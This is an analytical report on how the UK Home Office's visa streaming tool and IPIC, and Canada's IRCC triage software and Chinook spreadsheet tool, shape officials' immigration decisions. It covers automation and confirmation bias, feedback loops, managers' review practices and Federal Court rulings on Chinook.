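Istanbul's officers averaged 137 decisions a day each at their busiest, in October and November 2016, or about 3.1 minutes per decision. Bolt thought this left even experienced officers little time to consider the evidence carefully, especially in amber and red cases. Senior managers said that they had borrowed some decision-makers from elsewhere and that some staff may have worked slightly longer days, so the actual time per decision could have been a little longer.

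Istanbul's officers were already working at this pace before they adopted the streaming tool in August 2016, averaging 92 visit decisions a day in June and 90 in July. The pressure came from the number of applications and the Home Office's published deadlines for deciding them. Managers said they had agreed the benchmarks with staff. In Croydon, though, staff repeatedly told inspectors that quantity mattered more than quality, and one said a manager had emailed to demand more decisions without advising on how to make them.

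### What the Croydon figures show

Bolt obtained the results for every visit application that Croydon decided in January and February 2017:

| Rating | Applications | Granted (about) | Refused (about) | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 13,066 | 494 | 3.64% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 2,969 | 693 | 18.92% |
| Red | 6,421 | 3,120 | 3,301 | 51.41% |

Officers granted nearly half of the red applications, about 3,120, so they were not automatically following the tool's ratings. Because a red rating was a warning rather than an instruction to refuse, these grants are weaker evidence of disagreement than the hits that passenger analysts discarded. Still, an officer who granted a red application must have found the evidence good enough despite the warning.

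Officers refused about 494 green applications, or one in 27. This rate is harder to interpret because the tool may have been very good at picking out safe applicants, or officers with 5.6 minutes per application may have missed problems.

The rating also determined how officers spent their time. At the benchmark speeds, the two months' applications would have taken one officer about 542 working days:

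- green: 13,560 ÷ 75 = 181 days, a third of the time for 57 per cent of the applications
- amber: 3,662 ÷ 35 = 105 days
- red: 6,421 ÷ 25 = 257 days, nearly half of the time for 27 per cent of the applications

This is a sensible way to divide limited time if the ratings are right. But if the tool rated a weak application green, the officer had a third as long to notice the mistake.

### Why the figures cannot show the rating's influence

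Officers refused red applications about 14 times as often as green ones. Part of this gap must reflect real differences between applicants, because the tool used facts that matter to the decision, such as whether people had broken visa conditions before. Officers may also have found more grounds to refuse red applications because they checked them more closely. An officer who phones a red applicant's employer will occasionally learn that the job does not exist, but a green applicant with an invented job would probably get no such call.

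The rest may be confirmation bias, which Bolt describes as an unconscious reluctance to look for evidence against the rating, or to give it proper weight. It is a close relative of automation bias. Very different mixtures of the three would produce the same refusal rate:

| Invented office | Red cases refused without extra checks or a visible rating | Added by extra checks | Added by bias | Total refused |
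|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool | 48% | 3 points | 0 points | 51% |
| Influential tool | 20% | 11 points | 20 points | 51% |

The Home Office could only tell these offices apart by giving a random sample of red applications to officers who could not see the rating, some with the extra checks and some without. Croydon's deleted question also created an accidental experiment. If officers refused a larger share of the applications that had turned amber than of similar green ones the month before, the applicants could not have been the reason. Bolt reports the extra work the deletion caused, but not whether officers granted or refused the applications.

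The pattern was different for settlement, which allows people to live in Britain. Croydon granted 72.22 per cent of red applications and only 62.5 per cent of amber ones, the reverse of the expected order. Officers had a benchmark of 12 settlement decisions a day, or 35 minutes each, whatever the rating. Perhaps the rating mattered less when it did not affect how long officers had. But Bolt gives no totals, and 13 grants out of 18 and five out of eight would produce these percentages, so there may have been too few applications to support a conclusion.

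### Which decisions managers checked

Managers had to review decisions that departed from the rating, meaning refusals of green applications and grants of red ones. Croydon had over 3,600 of these decisions in two months. Shared among five managers over 41 working days, that is about 18 each per day, on top of their other work. Apart from general quality checks, managers did not have to review decisions that followed the rating.

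An officer who refused a green applicant or granted a red one could therefore expect a manager to review the case, while an officer who followed the rating could expect no review. These reviews could catch careless departures from the rating, but not the mistakes that confirmation bias would cause, which are granting a bad green application and refusing a good red one.

Granted applications with a green rating also left the least evidence on file. Officers were told to rely on a written note in these cases and not to keep copies of documents. Inspectors found incomplete or generic notes for 25 of the 40 Croydon grants they sampled, but for none of the 40 from Istanbul. In 13 of the Croydon notes, officers used much the same template, stating that they were satisfied with the evidence without describing any of it.

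According to a note on one amber case at Croydon, an officer had completed extra checks, but the Home Office admitted that nobody had done them. The applicant had asked to spend three months with his British wife, who was to pay for the trip. She earned £10,400 a year and had just over £400 in the bank. The Home Office pointed out that he had stayed for only 30 days. The inspectors replied that this counted against the decision to grant the visa, because he had asked for three months.

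An officer who copied a note may still have read the file, since copying saves time when each case gets only a few minutes. The managers' behaviour is more worrying. They told inspectors that the rating only indicated risk, but when inspectors later disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend them by citing the rating. This is the inspection's best evidence for Bolt's concern that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool".

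### The Home Office's answer on confirmation bias

Bolt recommended that the quality checks take account of confirmation bias in green cases. The Home Office refused, saying that the rating did not determine the decision and that officers had to assess every application against the Immigration Rules, whatever its rating. It also said that new checks, introduced in April 2017 after the inspection, included samples from all ratings and a daily random check that would cover approved green applications.

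The first argument is about what officers are supposed to do, which nobody disputed, rather than what they manage to do in 5.6 minutes. The random checks are a better answer because they could find mistakes that the old system missed. If 2 per cent of Croydon's 13,066 green grants were wrong, that would be about 261 bad decisions, and a random sample of 500 would contain about ten of them. But the managers would have to do these checks without seeing the rating.

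### The legal challenge

In early 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove brought a legal challenge against the tool. According to *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023), they argued that the tool, which used nationality data, amounted to unlawful race discrimination and contained feedback loops that could lead to further discrimination.

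Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 100 in each group submit false documents. The tool rates the first group red, and extra checks expose 80 of the 100. It rates the second group green, and hurried officers notice only 20. The Home Office therefore records false documents in 8 per cent of applications from the first country and 2 per cent from the second. If the tool then uses those records, the first country will look four times as risky as the second, although the true rate was the same for both.

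The Home Office relied on a ministerial authorisation that permits officials to scrutinise some nationalities more closely than others. It suspended the tool in August 2020 in response to the case, so no court ruled on either argument. Senior managers later acknowledged that the challenge had made them reconsider their approach. They also said the pandemic had been a good time to change systems because few people were applying.

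### A replacement that sorts by complexity

The system that followed sorted visit applications by complexity instead of risk. At first, junior staff called uploaders checked four things by hand:

- whether the applicant had travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in one of certain European countries, in the past five years
- whether the trip would cost the applicant no more than 10 per cent of their annual income
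- whether the applicant or a sponsor had been in work for the past two years
- whether the applicant planned to stay less than a month

An application that met at least three of these was "non-complex" and went to a junior officer. The rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one. For example, an application from a teacher in steady work who had never visited Europe, earned £20,000 and wanted to spend £1,500 on a two-week trip would be non-complex. If the same teacher wanted to stay for six weeks, the application would become complex.

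In November 2021 the Home Office automated part of its visa risk rating with a database. It had resumed using nationality as a factor the month before, under a new ministerial authorisation. By the end of 2022 the system contained 41 profiles that marked applications as complex, usually by combining a nationality with other details. One covered people of a particular nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular place. About 6 per cent of those who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The inspectors could not see how the profile would deal with this risk, because it included no specific check for officers to make.

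The new system may also have kept the old feedback problem. The list of nationalities that officials may scrutinise more closely depends partly on how many people from each country have claimed asylum and partly on how often officers refuse them under certain rules. Closer scrutiny can raise the refusal rate, which helps keep the country on the list.

### Does the new label influence officers less?

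Neal was broadly positive about the decisions. Inspectors found that officers generally judged applications on their merits and considered the evidence soundly. In a random sample of 100 applications, the system had routed 96 correctly. Three more were routed correctly at first, but staff should have moved them later, and one was plainly misrouted. "Complex" is also more neutral than "high risk" and does not suggest an answer as "red" did.

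But officers in a focus group complained of a growing number of routing errors, and one had "no faith" in the results. They blamed uploaders, who still entered details such as income and employment by hand. Uploaders had to process 70 applications a day in Croydon (one every 6 minutes) and 50 in Liverpool (one every 8.4 minutes). "We are not reading the information – we are just looking for trigger words," one said. The complaints are consistent with the sample, because an officer who decided 50 applications a day would see about two errors even if the system were right 96 per cent of the time.

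Disagreeing with the system was still awkward. To move an application from a junior to a senior officer, staff in Croydon had to withdraw it, deselect more than 100 junior officers one by one, and then reassign it.

In one part of the operation, managers had made it easier to refuse a visa than to grant one. Official policy was that applications matching certain profiles should go to a specialist team, which would consider extra checks before an officer decided. One manager said this had created too much work for one nationality, so officers now decided first and sent a case to the specialist team only if they wanted to grant the visa, while refusals stood without further checks.

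The specialist team identified 80 to 100 forgeries in one week in Croydon. But checking only the applications that officers want to grant cannot help applicants whose genuine documents an officer has doubted. It also gives busy officers a reason to follow the profile, because a refusal ends the case sooner.

Inspectors asked how managers made sure that routing did not influence decisions. An operational manager replied that there was a risk profile and an equality impact assessment, which is a check on whether a policy might disadvantage particular groups. Neither measures whether the label changes officers' decisions.

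### How IPIC selects people for enforcement

IPIC deals with people already in Britain who may have no right to stay. The Home Office began testing it in 2016 and has extended it since 2019. The department has revealed little about the tool voluntarily. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes how the campaign group made freedom-of-information requests for a year before the department disclosed redacted training guides. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still listed IPIC among the tools being "trialled or used".

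Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office*, a legal complaint based on those guides, gives the fullest account of how IPIC works. Like the streaming tool, IPIC applies rules written by people and does not learn from data. It has different sets of rules for recommending people for different actions. Some help to prepare removals, and others concern EU citizens refused permission to stay, or people who have lost contact with the authorities. Another set identifies people whose details the Home Office could share with other public bodies, which might then charge them for health care or stop their benefits. The data include criminal records, travel documents and signs of poor health or vulnerability.

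A manager sets up a group of caseworkers for one type of action, and IPIC gives them a list of people in order of priority. For some actions, managers or caseworkers can filter the list by age or nationality. A Home Office assessment mentions using the filters to find people for charter flights. A manager filling a flight to one country could therefore show the group only that country's nationals. The caseworkers would still decide each case, but, like Facebook's reviewers, they would have little say over whose cases they saw.

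### What it takes to accept or reject

In removal cases, the caseworker opens a person's record and sees tabs for personal details, documents, family, vulnerability, potential harm, any barriers to removal and whether the person has been reporting to the authorities. The training guide says to check the main Home Office databases as well. The caseworker then has three options:

| Choice | What the screen requires | Time to change it |
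|---|---|---|
| Accept | No reason | 5 days |
| Reject | A reason from a menu, with an optional box for more detail | 20 days |
| Put on hold | A reason from a menu, such as referral to a manager | Until the caseworker accepts or rejects |

After a rejection, the caseworker must also update other systems so that IPIC does not recommend the person again. Privacy International calls these differences "design nudges" and argues that they encourage rubber-stamping, particularly when the Home Office is trying to clear a backlog.

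The nudge toward accepting is real but may be small, since a caseworker who rejects a recommendation can choose a reason from a menu in seconds, without writing anything. Accepting can also create more work later. One set of rules recommends people for digital reporting to the authorities, and according to its guide, a caseworker who accepts must still set the person up for it. A caseworker who wanted to avoid work might therefore prefer to reject. Data on how long caseworkers spend on each case, and what they choose when they are busiest, would show which pressure is stronger.

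The different time limits are harder to defend. A caseworker who wrongly rejects a recommendation has 20 days to change the decision, but one who wrongly accepts a recommendation has only five. Wrongly accepting one can do more harm, since it may contribute to someone's detention or removal. The Home Office may want accepted cases to move quickly, but the shorter limit leaves caseworkers less time to correct the mistake that can do more harm.

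Recording why staff reject a recommendation is meant to help the Home Office find faults in its rules and data, and the ICO recommends keeping such records. But the Home Office's evaluation of the pilot found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and it recommended changing the menu of reasons. The menu may have lacked the reasons staff needed, or staff may have chosen "not listed" because it was quick. Either way, the Home Office would have learned little from the records about what was wrong with the recommendations.

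The evaluation also noted that caseworkers accepted more cases than under earlier systems. Privacy International sees this as a sign of rubber-stamping. It could equally mean that IPIC was better at finding suitable cases, since the Home Office introduced it partly to save staff from searching for them.

Caseworkers do reject some recommendations. The examples that Privacy International obtained from lawyers' files involve obvious obstacles, such as a missing travel document. They show that someone looked at the record, but such facts are as easy to check as a date of birth in an airline booking. Deciding whether to detain someone is much harder, because the official has to weigh how soon removal is likely, whether the person is dangerous and how detention would affect someone vulnerable. Privacy International objects that the guides do not explain how to weigh these factors, and it found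 no evidence that caseworkers weigh them when responding to an IPIC recommendation.

### The complaint and the Home Office's position

Privacy International submitted its complaint to the ICO on 18 August 2025. The group argues, among other things, that people do not know IPIC is using their data and cannot contest its recommendations, and that human review may be too superficial to count in law. Whether it counts depends on what makes human involvement meaningful.

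The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office used in regular reviews of migrants wearing GPS ankle tags. It recommended either keeping the tag or replacing it with a handheld tracker that scans the user's fingerprints. It never recommended ending the monitoring. The tool also calculated a "harm score" that set the minimum time a person had to wear an ankle tag, and Privacy International says caseworkers had no authority to change the result.

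The Home Office carried out 1,768 reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when it was using the tool in every case. It ended monitoring altogether in 0.9 per cent of them, or about 16. The rate could be low partly because officials honestly believed that most of the people still needed monitoring. But if the complaint describes the tool correctly, reviewers were not authorised to change the score and had no easy way to choose the most lenient outcome. That would be closer to quasi-automation than anything the evidence shows about IPIC. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it improved efficiency. Privacy International disputes this, citing an official letter from May 2024 that refers to an automated recommendation.

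ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) describes the Home Office's position on IPIC in an earlier dispute over what it had to disclose. The Home Office said that IPIC only suggests which cases to work on next and that a person reviews every recommendation before a decision that would affect a migrant. Staff are "encouraged to reject" unsuitable recommendations and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. An accepted recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system.

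The absence of acceptance targets is a point in the Home Office's favour, since targets helped to turn staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme into rubber stamps, but a backlog can still put pressure on caseworkers. The later step is a safeguard only if the person entering the action considers the case again. If the same caseworker simply copies the accepted recommendation into another system, they have still made only one decision. Privacy International points out that the Home Office told the ICO that IPIC involves no profiling, but the Home Office's own data protection assessment accepted that it does.

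### The regulator's response

The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC in a November 2024 freedom of information ruling, which allowed the department to keep parts of its documents secret. In that ruling, made nine months before the complaint, the ICO did not decide whether caseworkers' review was adequate under data protection law.

Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the ICO is looking into Privacy International's complaint. The group's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists no outcome. The ICO has acted on the group's complaints before, issuing a formal warning to the Home Office over GPS tagging.

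In November 2026 the regulator reprimanded the Home Office over a different system, a border watchlist platform called Helios. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) explains that inaccurate records led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks. Under the previous system, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. After Helios replaced it in October 2024, only the owner of the original data could correct a record, and officers had no dedicated way to report a mistake. The Home Office also told officers to leave out personal information when they reported errors, which made it almost impossible to identify the record.

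The reprimand is relevant to any tool that relies on Home Office records, though it is not about IPIC itself. An officer with the time and confidence to reject a false warning may still be unable to remove its cause, so the same person can be stopped again on the next trip.

### Why checking only disagreement can fail

The streaming tool and IPIC both made it harder to disagree than to agree. Managers reviewed decisions in which officers departed from a visa rating, and caseworkers have to give a reason when they reject an IPIC recommendation.

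There is a good argument for this. If software is usually right, a decision that departs from it is more likely to be a mistake than one that follows it, so an organisation with few managers should check the departures first. But this becomes less effective as officers become more deferential. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases:

| Invented officer | Overrides | Mistaken overrides | Software errors the officer accepts | Share of all mistakes found by checking overrides |
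|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Deferential | 10 | 5 | 45 | 10% |

A manager who checked every override would find 20 of the independent officer's 40 mistakes but only five of the deferential officer's 50. The deferential officer would seem to perform better, with fewer overrides to explain and fewer mistakes found.

The remedy is to also check some decisions that agree with the rating or recommendation. The Home Office says it has done this for visas since 2017. In IPIC, it could ask caseworkers for a reason after a random tenth of acceptances, and have a second caseworker decide some of the same cases without seeing the recommendation. It could also publish how often caseworkers reject recommendations for each type of action. IPIC already produces reports for managers on caseworkers' activity and stores recommendations for at least five years, so this would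 take little extra work.

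## Canadian visa triage and the Chinook tool

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses two systems that people often confuse. Triage software sorts visitor visa applications and can find routine applicants eligible, but it never refuses anyone. Chinook is a spreadsheet-based tool that shows officers condensed details of many applications at once and helps them write refusals. Unlike Britain's streaming tool, neither shows officers a red or green rating. In some Canadian refusals, officers clearly ignored what the applicant had written, but it is much harder to show that software was the reason.

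### How triage finds an applicant eligible

IRCC began using triage for online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018 and added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a summary of internal documents by the law firm Meurrens Law, describes two sets of rules in the system for applications from China. Officers in Beijing wrote the first set using statistics, trends and past cases. Software produced the second by trying millions of combinations of facts about past applicants and keeping those that were reliably associated with one outcome.

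The software arranges these facts in a decision tree. In an invented example, 2,000 past applicants had visited Canada before, had a steady job and planned a short stay, and officers approved 1,980 of them. This path has a confidence of 1,980 ÷ 2,000 = 99 per cent. If the department required 98 per cent, the path would become a rule, and the software would approve the eligibility of the next applicant who matched it. It would do the same for someone resembling the 20 whom officers had refused, unless another rule prevented it.

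This creates a risk similar to the feedback loop that campaigners alleged in Britain. If officers refused too many people from one group in the past, fewer of its members would qualify for automatic approval and more would have to wait for an officer.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's official impact assessment of triage and a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. The reviewers suggested experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain.

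### What triage leaves for the officer

After the software finds an applicant eligible, an officer checks admissibility, including security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that eligibility assessment is 87 per cent faster for simple files. The officer may reassess eligibility if something in the file casts doubt on it, but normally has no reason to check. The eligibility decision is close to quasi-automated, though a mistake would usually benefit the applicant.

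The department sends a percentage of these applications for full human review anyway, so it checks some cases in which nobody has disagreed with the software. The 2022 briefing does not give that percentage. It also does not report how often the reviewers reach a different answer, which would be the most useful figure.

All other applications go to an officer for an ordinary assessment. According to the impact assessment, as Das and colleagues describe it, officers do not know the triage rules or see the software's analysis. That removes the most obvious source of bias in the British system. But an officer who has to assess eligibility can guess that the software did not approve the file. Suppose triage approves 400 of 1,000 applications and redirects 20 of those for full review. Officers then assess 620 files, 600 of which (97 per cent) the software did not approve.

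The department teaches officers that a missing approval is not a reason to refuse. It could test whether this training works by mixing in more of the approved files and comparing refusal rates for similar applicants.

### An officer's work in Chinook

The department's main case system, the Global Case Management System, spreads each application over several screens that can load slowly, especially in offices with poor internet connections. A team of immigration officers and technical staff built Chinook in Microsoft Excel to get round this, and the department introduced it in March 2018. Balakrishnan (2021), in *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*, drew on court testimony by Andie Daponte, a department director who had helped to create it. Overseas study permit applications had more than tripled between 2011 and 2019. Officers use Chinook for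 these, for work permits and for visitor visas, in roughly the following steps:

1. Chinook copies details of a batch of applications into a spreadsheet, with columns for facts such as age, marital status, citizenship and purpose of visit.
2. An assistant may add a summary of the applicant's finances and travel history.
3. The spreadsheet shows any risk indicators or flagged words, along with notes from other automated tools, such as whether the applicant is a minor.
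4. The officer reviews the application, opens the documents in the main system if necessary, and may write working notes as reminders.
5. The officer decides. For a refusal, the officer picks reasons from a list and a "notes generator" suggests the wording, which the officer can change or replace.
6. The decision and any refusal reasons go into the main system, and staff delete the spreadsheet that day.

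The department says that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions. According to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), the tool does not make reviews less thorough. When officers open it, they see a warning that it does not replace reading the documents. Strictly speaking, then, an officer who refuses an application in Chinook is usually not approving a machine's decision. The danger is that the officer has too little information, or uses the ready-made wording instead of giving a reason.

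The notes generator also makes refusing easier. Officers have to give a rationale for a refusal, and writing one from scratch would make refusing slower than approving. At the British border, paperwork of this kind discourages refusals. Choosing a rationale from a list removes much of this work, both for officers who have good grounds to refuse and for those who have barely looked at the application.

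The refusal rate for study permits rose after Chinook was introduced, from 34 per cent in 2018 to 40 per cent in 2019 and 53 per cent in 2020. When a lawyer asked Daponte whether Chinook had caused this, the government's counsel advised him not to answer. But the rate had already been rising slowly, from 31 per cent in 2016, and the pandemic disrupted applications in 2020. Officers did not have to use Chinook, and Daponte could not confirm how many did. Comparing refusal rates at offices that adopted it at different times would better test whether it had an effect.

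### Where risk indicators come from

Experienced officers submit the risk indicators and keywords that appear in Chinook. Some keywords help the applicant, for instance by marking a wedding or conference so that an officer handles the case quickly. The department does not publish the keywords connected to investigations, arguing that publishing them would help fraudsters.

Since 2023 the department has also used the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which searches past applications for patterns linked to problems such as fraud. Its output goes to an officer in a risk assessment unit, not directly to the officer deciding the case. The risk assessment officer decides whether to investigate, then passes on any findings. The deciding officer therefore receives a fact, such as that a bank statement was forged, rather than an unverified warning.

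Officers can also approve patterns from this tool for use as indicators in Chinook. An indicator on a file could influence an officer much as a red rating might have in Britain. The department does not track the use of indicators globally, so it cannot readily say how often officers approve applications that carry one.

### What the condensed view leaves out

A spreadsheet cell can show a fact but has little room for its explanation. Abigail Ocran, from Ghana, wanted to study business in Calgary, and her uncle in Canada was paying for her studies. An officer refused her partly because the person paying seemed too distant a connection, and partly because her family ties to Canada might keep her there. Her lawyer argued that a thorough review would have exposed the problem, but the Federal Court dismissed her challenge in 2022.

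The officer must review everything and agree with the assistant's summary before relying on it. But Daponte testified that Chinook does not track whether the officer goes back to the full file. It also has no oversight function for managers to review later how the officer reached the decision. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who studies these tools, worries that separating nationality and age from the rest of a person's story makes discrimination easier.

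Officers may well open the documents in most cases. A log of which documents they opened, and for how long, would show whether refusals are more common when officers rely on the spreadsheet alone.

### How much time officers save and spend

The department's first efficiency figure, a gain of 18 to 30 per cent, comes from a December 2020 sample study of its overseas offices. The department attributes the gain to fewer delays from slow systems and to shorter reviews. In 2021 Daponte told the court that Chinook let the department process up to 35 per cent more applications. IRCC's *Processing aids* gives the same figure, relative to using the main system alone, and says it varies by office.

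These figures may be two ways of expressing a similar result, because "efficiency" could mean either of two things:

| Meaning of an 18 to 30 per cent gain | Time per application | Applications in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Officers process that many more applications | 15 to 23% less | 18 to 30% more |
| Each application takes that much less time | 18 to 30% less | 22 to 43% more |

On the second meaning, 35 per cent falls within the range. On the first, it is higher than anything the study found.

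A gain of this size could come from less waiting rather than less careful work. If an application takes 12 minutes and three of those are spent waiting for screens to load, removing the wait lets an officer process 33 per cent more applications with no less reading. Skipping three minutes of reading would produce the same gain. The department would need to time loading and reading separately to show which happened.

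Estimates of the total time per application conflict more sharply. Immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes reviewing each temporary application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, which does not identify the document behind the figures. Jona Zyfi, a University of Toronto researcher, gave an average of 11 minutes in a slide about Chinook (Zyfi, 2023, in *Probing automation in Canada's immigration processes*). The slide lists 32 offices abroad and one in Ottawa, but does not give a source for the average or define what it covers.

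A seven-hour working day allows about 38 applications at 11 minutes each, or 210 at two minutes each. The slower rate is close to the British benchmark for amber cases. The faster rate exceeds that of the visa office in Istanbul at its busiest, when officers averaged 3.1 minutes. The Canadian figures could both be right if the two-minute figure covers only the officer's review and the 11-minute figure also includes the assistant's summary and administrative work. Without the underlying records, neither figure is firm enough to show that officers lack time.

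### Why courts judge the reasons and not the tool

Applicants who think Chinook affected their case can ask the Federal Court to review the refusal. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, the judge asks whether the decision is reasonable, meaning that its reasons make sense in light of the law and the evidence. If they do not, the judge sends the application to a different officer for a new decision rather than granting the visa.

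Majid Haghshenas, who wanted to open a business in Canada installing lifts and escalators, argued that artificial intelligence in Chinook had produced the refusal of his application. In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Brown of the Federal Court accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which the department denies, but held that an officer had made the decision. The judge also held that whether a decision was reasonable did not depend on whether AI had played a part, and that to hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance". The officer had given specific reasons, including that the business plan projected large profits without evidence of any clients, and the court upheld the refusal.

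Afzal Raja, who planned to open a Pakistani restaurant in Ontario, also lost his Federal Court case, *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). He argued that Chinook worked too fast to allow a proper assessment, but he did not show what it had caused the officer to miss. Justice Ahmed found no evidence that the tool had made the process unfair. The officer had wrongly written that Raja was not a director of his company, but the judge considered this a minor error compared with doubts about the company's ownership, location and projected sales.

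Other applicants won because the reasons for refusing them did not make sense. In *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Grammond of the Federal Court noted stock sentences that appeared to come from Chinook. The officer had doubted an engineer's plan to take a business degree, partly because the engineer already had a job and his employer had promised him a promotion without mentioning a pay rise. The judge called these reasons "devoid of logic" and quashed the refusal.

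Five days later, the same judge decided the case of Kimia Khosravi, a tour guide who had previously worked in oil and gas. She wanted a hotel management diploma so that she could build a resort on family land in Iran. The officer called the course redundant because she already had a higher qualification. Her study plan explained the change of career, but in a spreadsheet a one-year diploma after a master's degree looks like a step down. In the Federal Court's *Khosravi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Grammond suggested that the officer took a few facts and generated reasons "by ticking boxes". He quashed the decision but did not know whether Chinook was to blame, and warned that a tool giving officers a "truncated vision" of an application could lead to unreasonable decisions.

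There is a good argument for judging a decision only by its reasons. An applicant whose evidence an officer ignored deserves a new decision even if the officer used pen and paper, and a well-reasoned refusal is still sound if the officer read the application in a spreadsheet. Under this approach, applicants also do not have to prove how the software works, and Khosravi won without doing so.

But judging cases one at a time can miss a tool's overall influence. Suppose officers would refuse 40 of 100 borderline applicants without a risk indicator and 60 with one. A competent officer could write reasonable grounds for each of the 20 extra refusals, and a court could uphold them all. Only a comparison of many cases would reveal the effect. Court results also can't show how common bad refusals are, because few applicants sue and those who do probably have stronger cases than most.

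### The notes that officers delete

Fatemah Mehrara's case tested Chinook most thoroughly. Mehrara had run a production business in Iran until the pandemic halted it, and wanted to study management in Canada so that she could start another. The officer who refused her application could not see why a self-employed person would want to study. In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Justice Battista of the Federal Court quashed the refusal because the officer had not engaged with her explanation, but rejected her arguments about Chinook.

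Mehrara's lawyers, who included Moayyed, had calculated how little time the officer could have spent on the file. The judge gave the calculation no weight because it depended on untested assumptions that the government disputed. The lawyers also asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that an officer has considered all the evidence. The judge kept the presumption, since officers would otherwise have to list and analyse every document. Applicants can still overcome it by pointing to important evidence that the officer's reasons do not address.

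Proving that the tool itself caused the problem is much harder. An applicant can normally ask the court to order the government to produce relevant records, but Mehrara's lawyers thought this pointless because staff had deleted the Chinook material. Daponte had explained that the department told officers to delete the spreadsheets daily because they posed privacy risks and would need heavy redaction before release. Before deleting a spreadsheet, officers copy their reasons and any risk indicators into the main system, but not their working notes.

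Justice Battista held that these notes were not needed to judge the refusal. They record passing thoughts, and judicial review would become unworkable if courts examined every idea an officer had considered and dropped. That rule is sensible for deciding whether reasons are adequate, but the notes could still show whether an officer exercised judgement. If two officers use the same ready-made paragraph and delete their notes, their refusals look identical, even if one had noted the main points of the study plan and a doubt about each while the other had written only "lower degree, refuse".

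The judge did warn that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly where an application carries a risk indicator. Mehrara's application had none, and the officer testified that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were. So the most difficult question, whether an indicator had swayed the officer, did not arise. It may not come up soon, since Moayyed says she has seen the language of risk indicators only a handful of times in thousands of cases.

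*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) concludes from these cases that an applicant must connect the tool to a specific error. The standard may be getting stricter. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that a 2025 ruling, *Pjetracaj*, points towards requiring "clear evidence" about the use of AI. If so, applicants will need better proof of the process, even though its most revealing records are kept for less than a day.

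The department promised to assess Chinook's impact itself and expected to finish in autumn 2023. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* still listed the assessment as in progress in June 2026.

### What applicants make of the system

Applicants know much less than judges about how the department handles their files. Das and colleagues compared the official account of triage with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Only nine of the impact assessment's 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer. The researchers coded these answers and the peer review for what they revealed about official procedures, human discretion and the algorithm.

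The researchers then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, the earliest from June 2021. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, which they read and interpreted. Three topics concerned visitor visas specifically: reasons for refusal, delays, and when or how to apply.

The researchers found three gaps between the official account and applicants' experience. The first is in knowledge, because the peer review praised the decision tree as transparent while applicants were guessing how much money they needed in the bank. The writer of one post asked "Is this not enough?" after an officer cited insufficient funds in refusing a transit visa to a traveller who had 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour stopover.

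The second gap concerns nationality. Officials describe one set of rules, while applicants suspect that their passport or visa office affects the result. The third concerns time. The impact assessment rates the system's effects on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but people posted about delays and refusals that disrupted job offers and kept parents from helping during a pregnancy.

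The study is good evidence that the official documents do not answer applicants' questions, but weak evidence about triage itself. The three visitor visa topics made up only about 5 per cent of the posts, or roughly 160, and people who have been refused or have waited a long time have more reason to post. Applicants also could not tell whether software had affected their case, since a delay might come from triage, a security check or a shortage of staff. Their suspicions about nationality do not measure refusal rates.

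The department told New Canadian Media that officers assess every application fairly "regardless of country of origin" and that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, pointed out that applicants have no formal way to challenge the triage classification.

### Published reasons and invented job duties

IRCC's 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises people "clear information and processes to challenge" the outcomes of the department's systems. It reports that the department's automation has assessed more than seven million applications across several programmes since 2017. It repeats that no tool refuses applications or recommends refusal, and rules out self-adapting systems as generally unsuitable for these decisions. Mario Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer, argues that risk indicators, case summaries and refusal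 templates already do more than assist, because they structure the information officers see (Bellissimo (2026)).

According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*, the department has sent the officer's decision note with most refusals of temporary applications since July 2025, and with most refusals of permanent residence since May 2026. These applicants no longer have to request the reasons separately, but the note contains the final reasons, which may be stock wording, and the department can remove sensitive parts. The department advises people who go to court to state that they have not received the reasons, so that the court can request the complete version.

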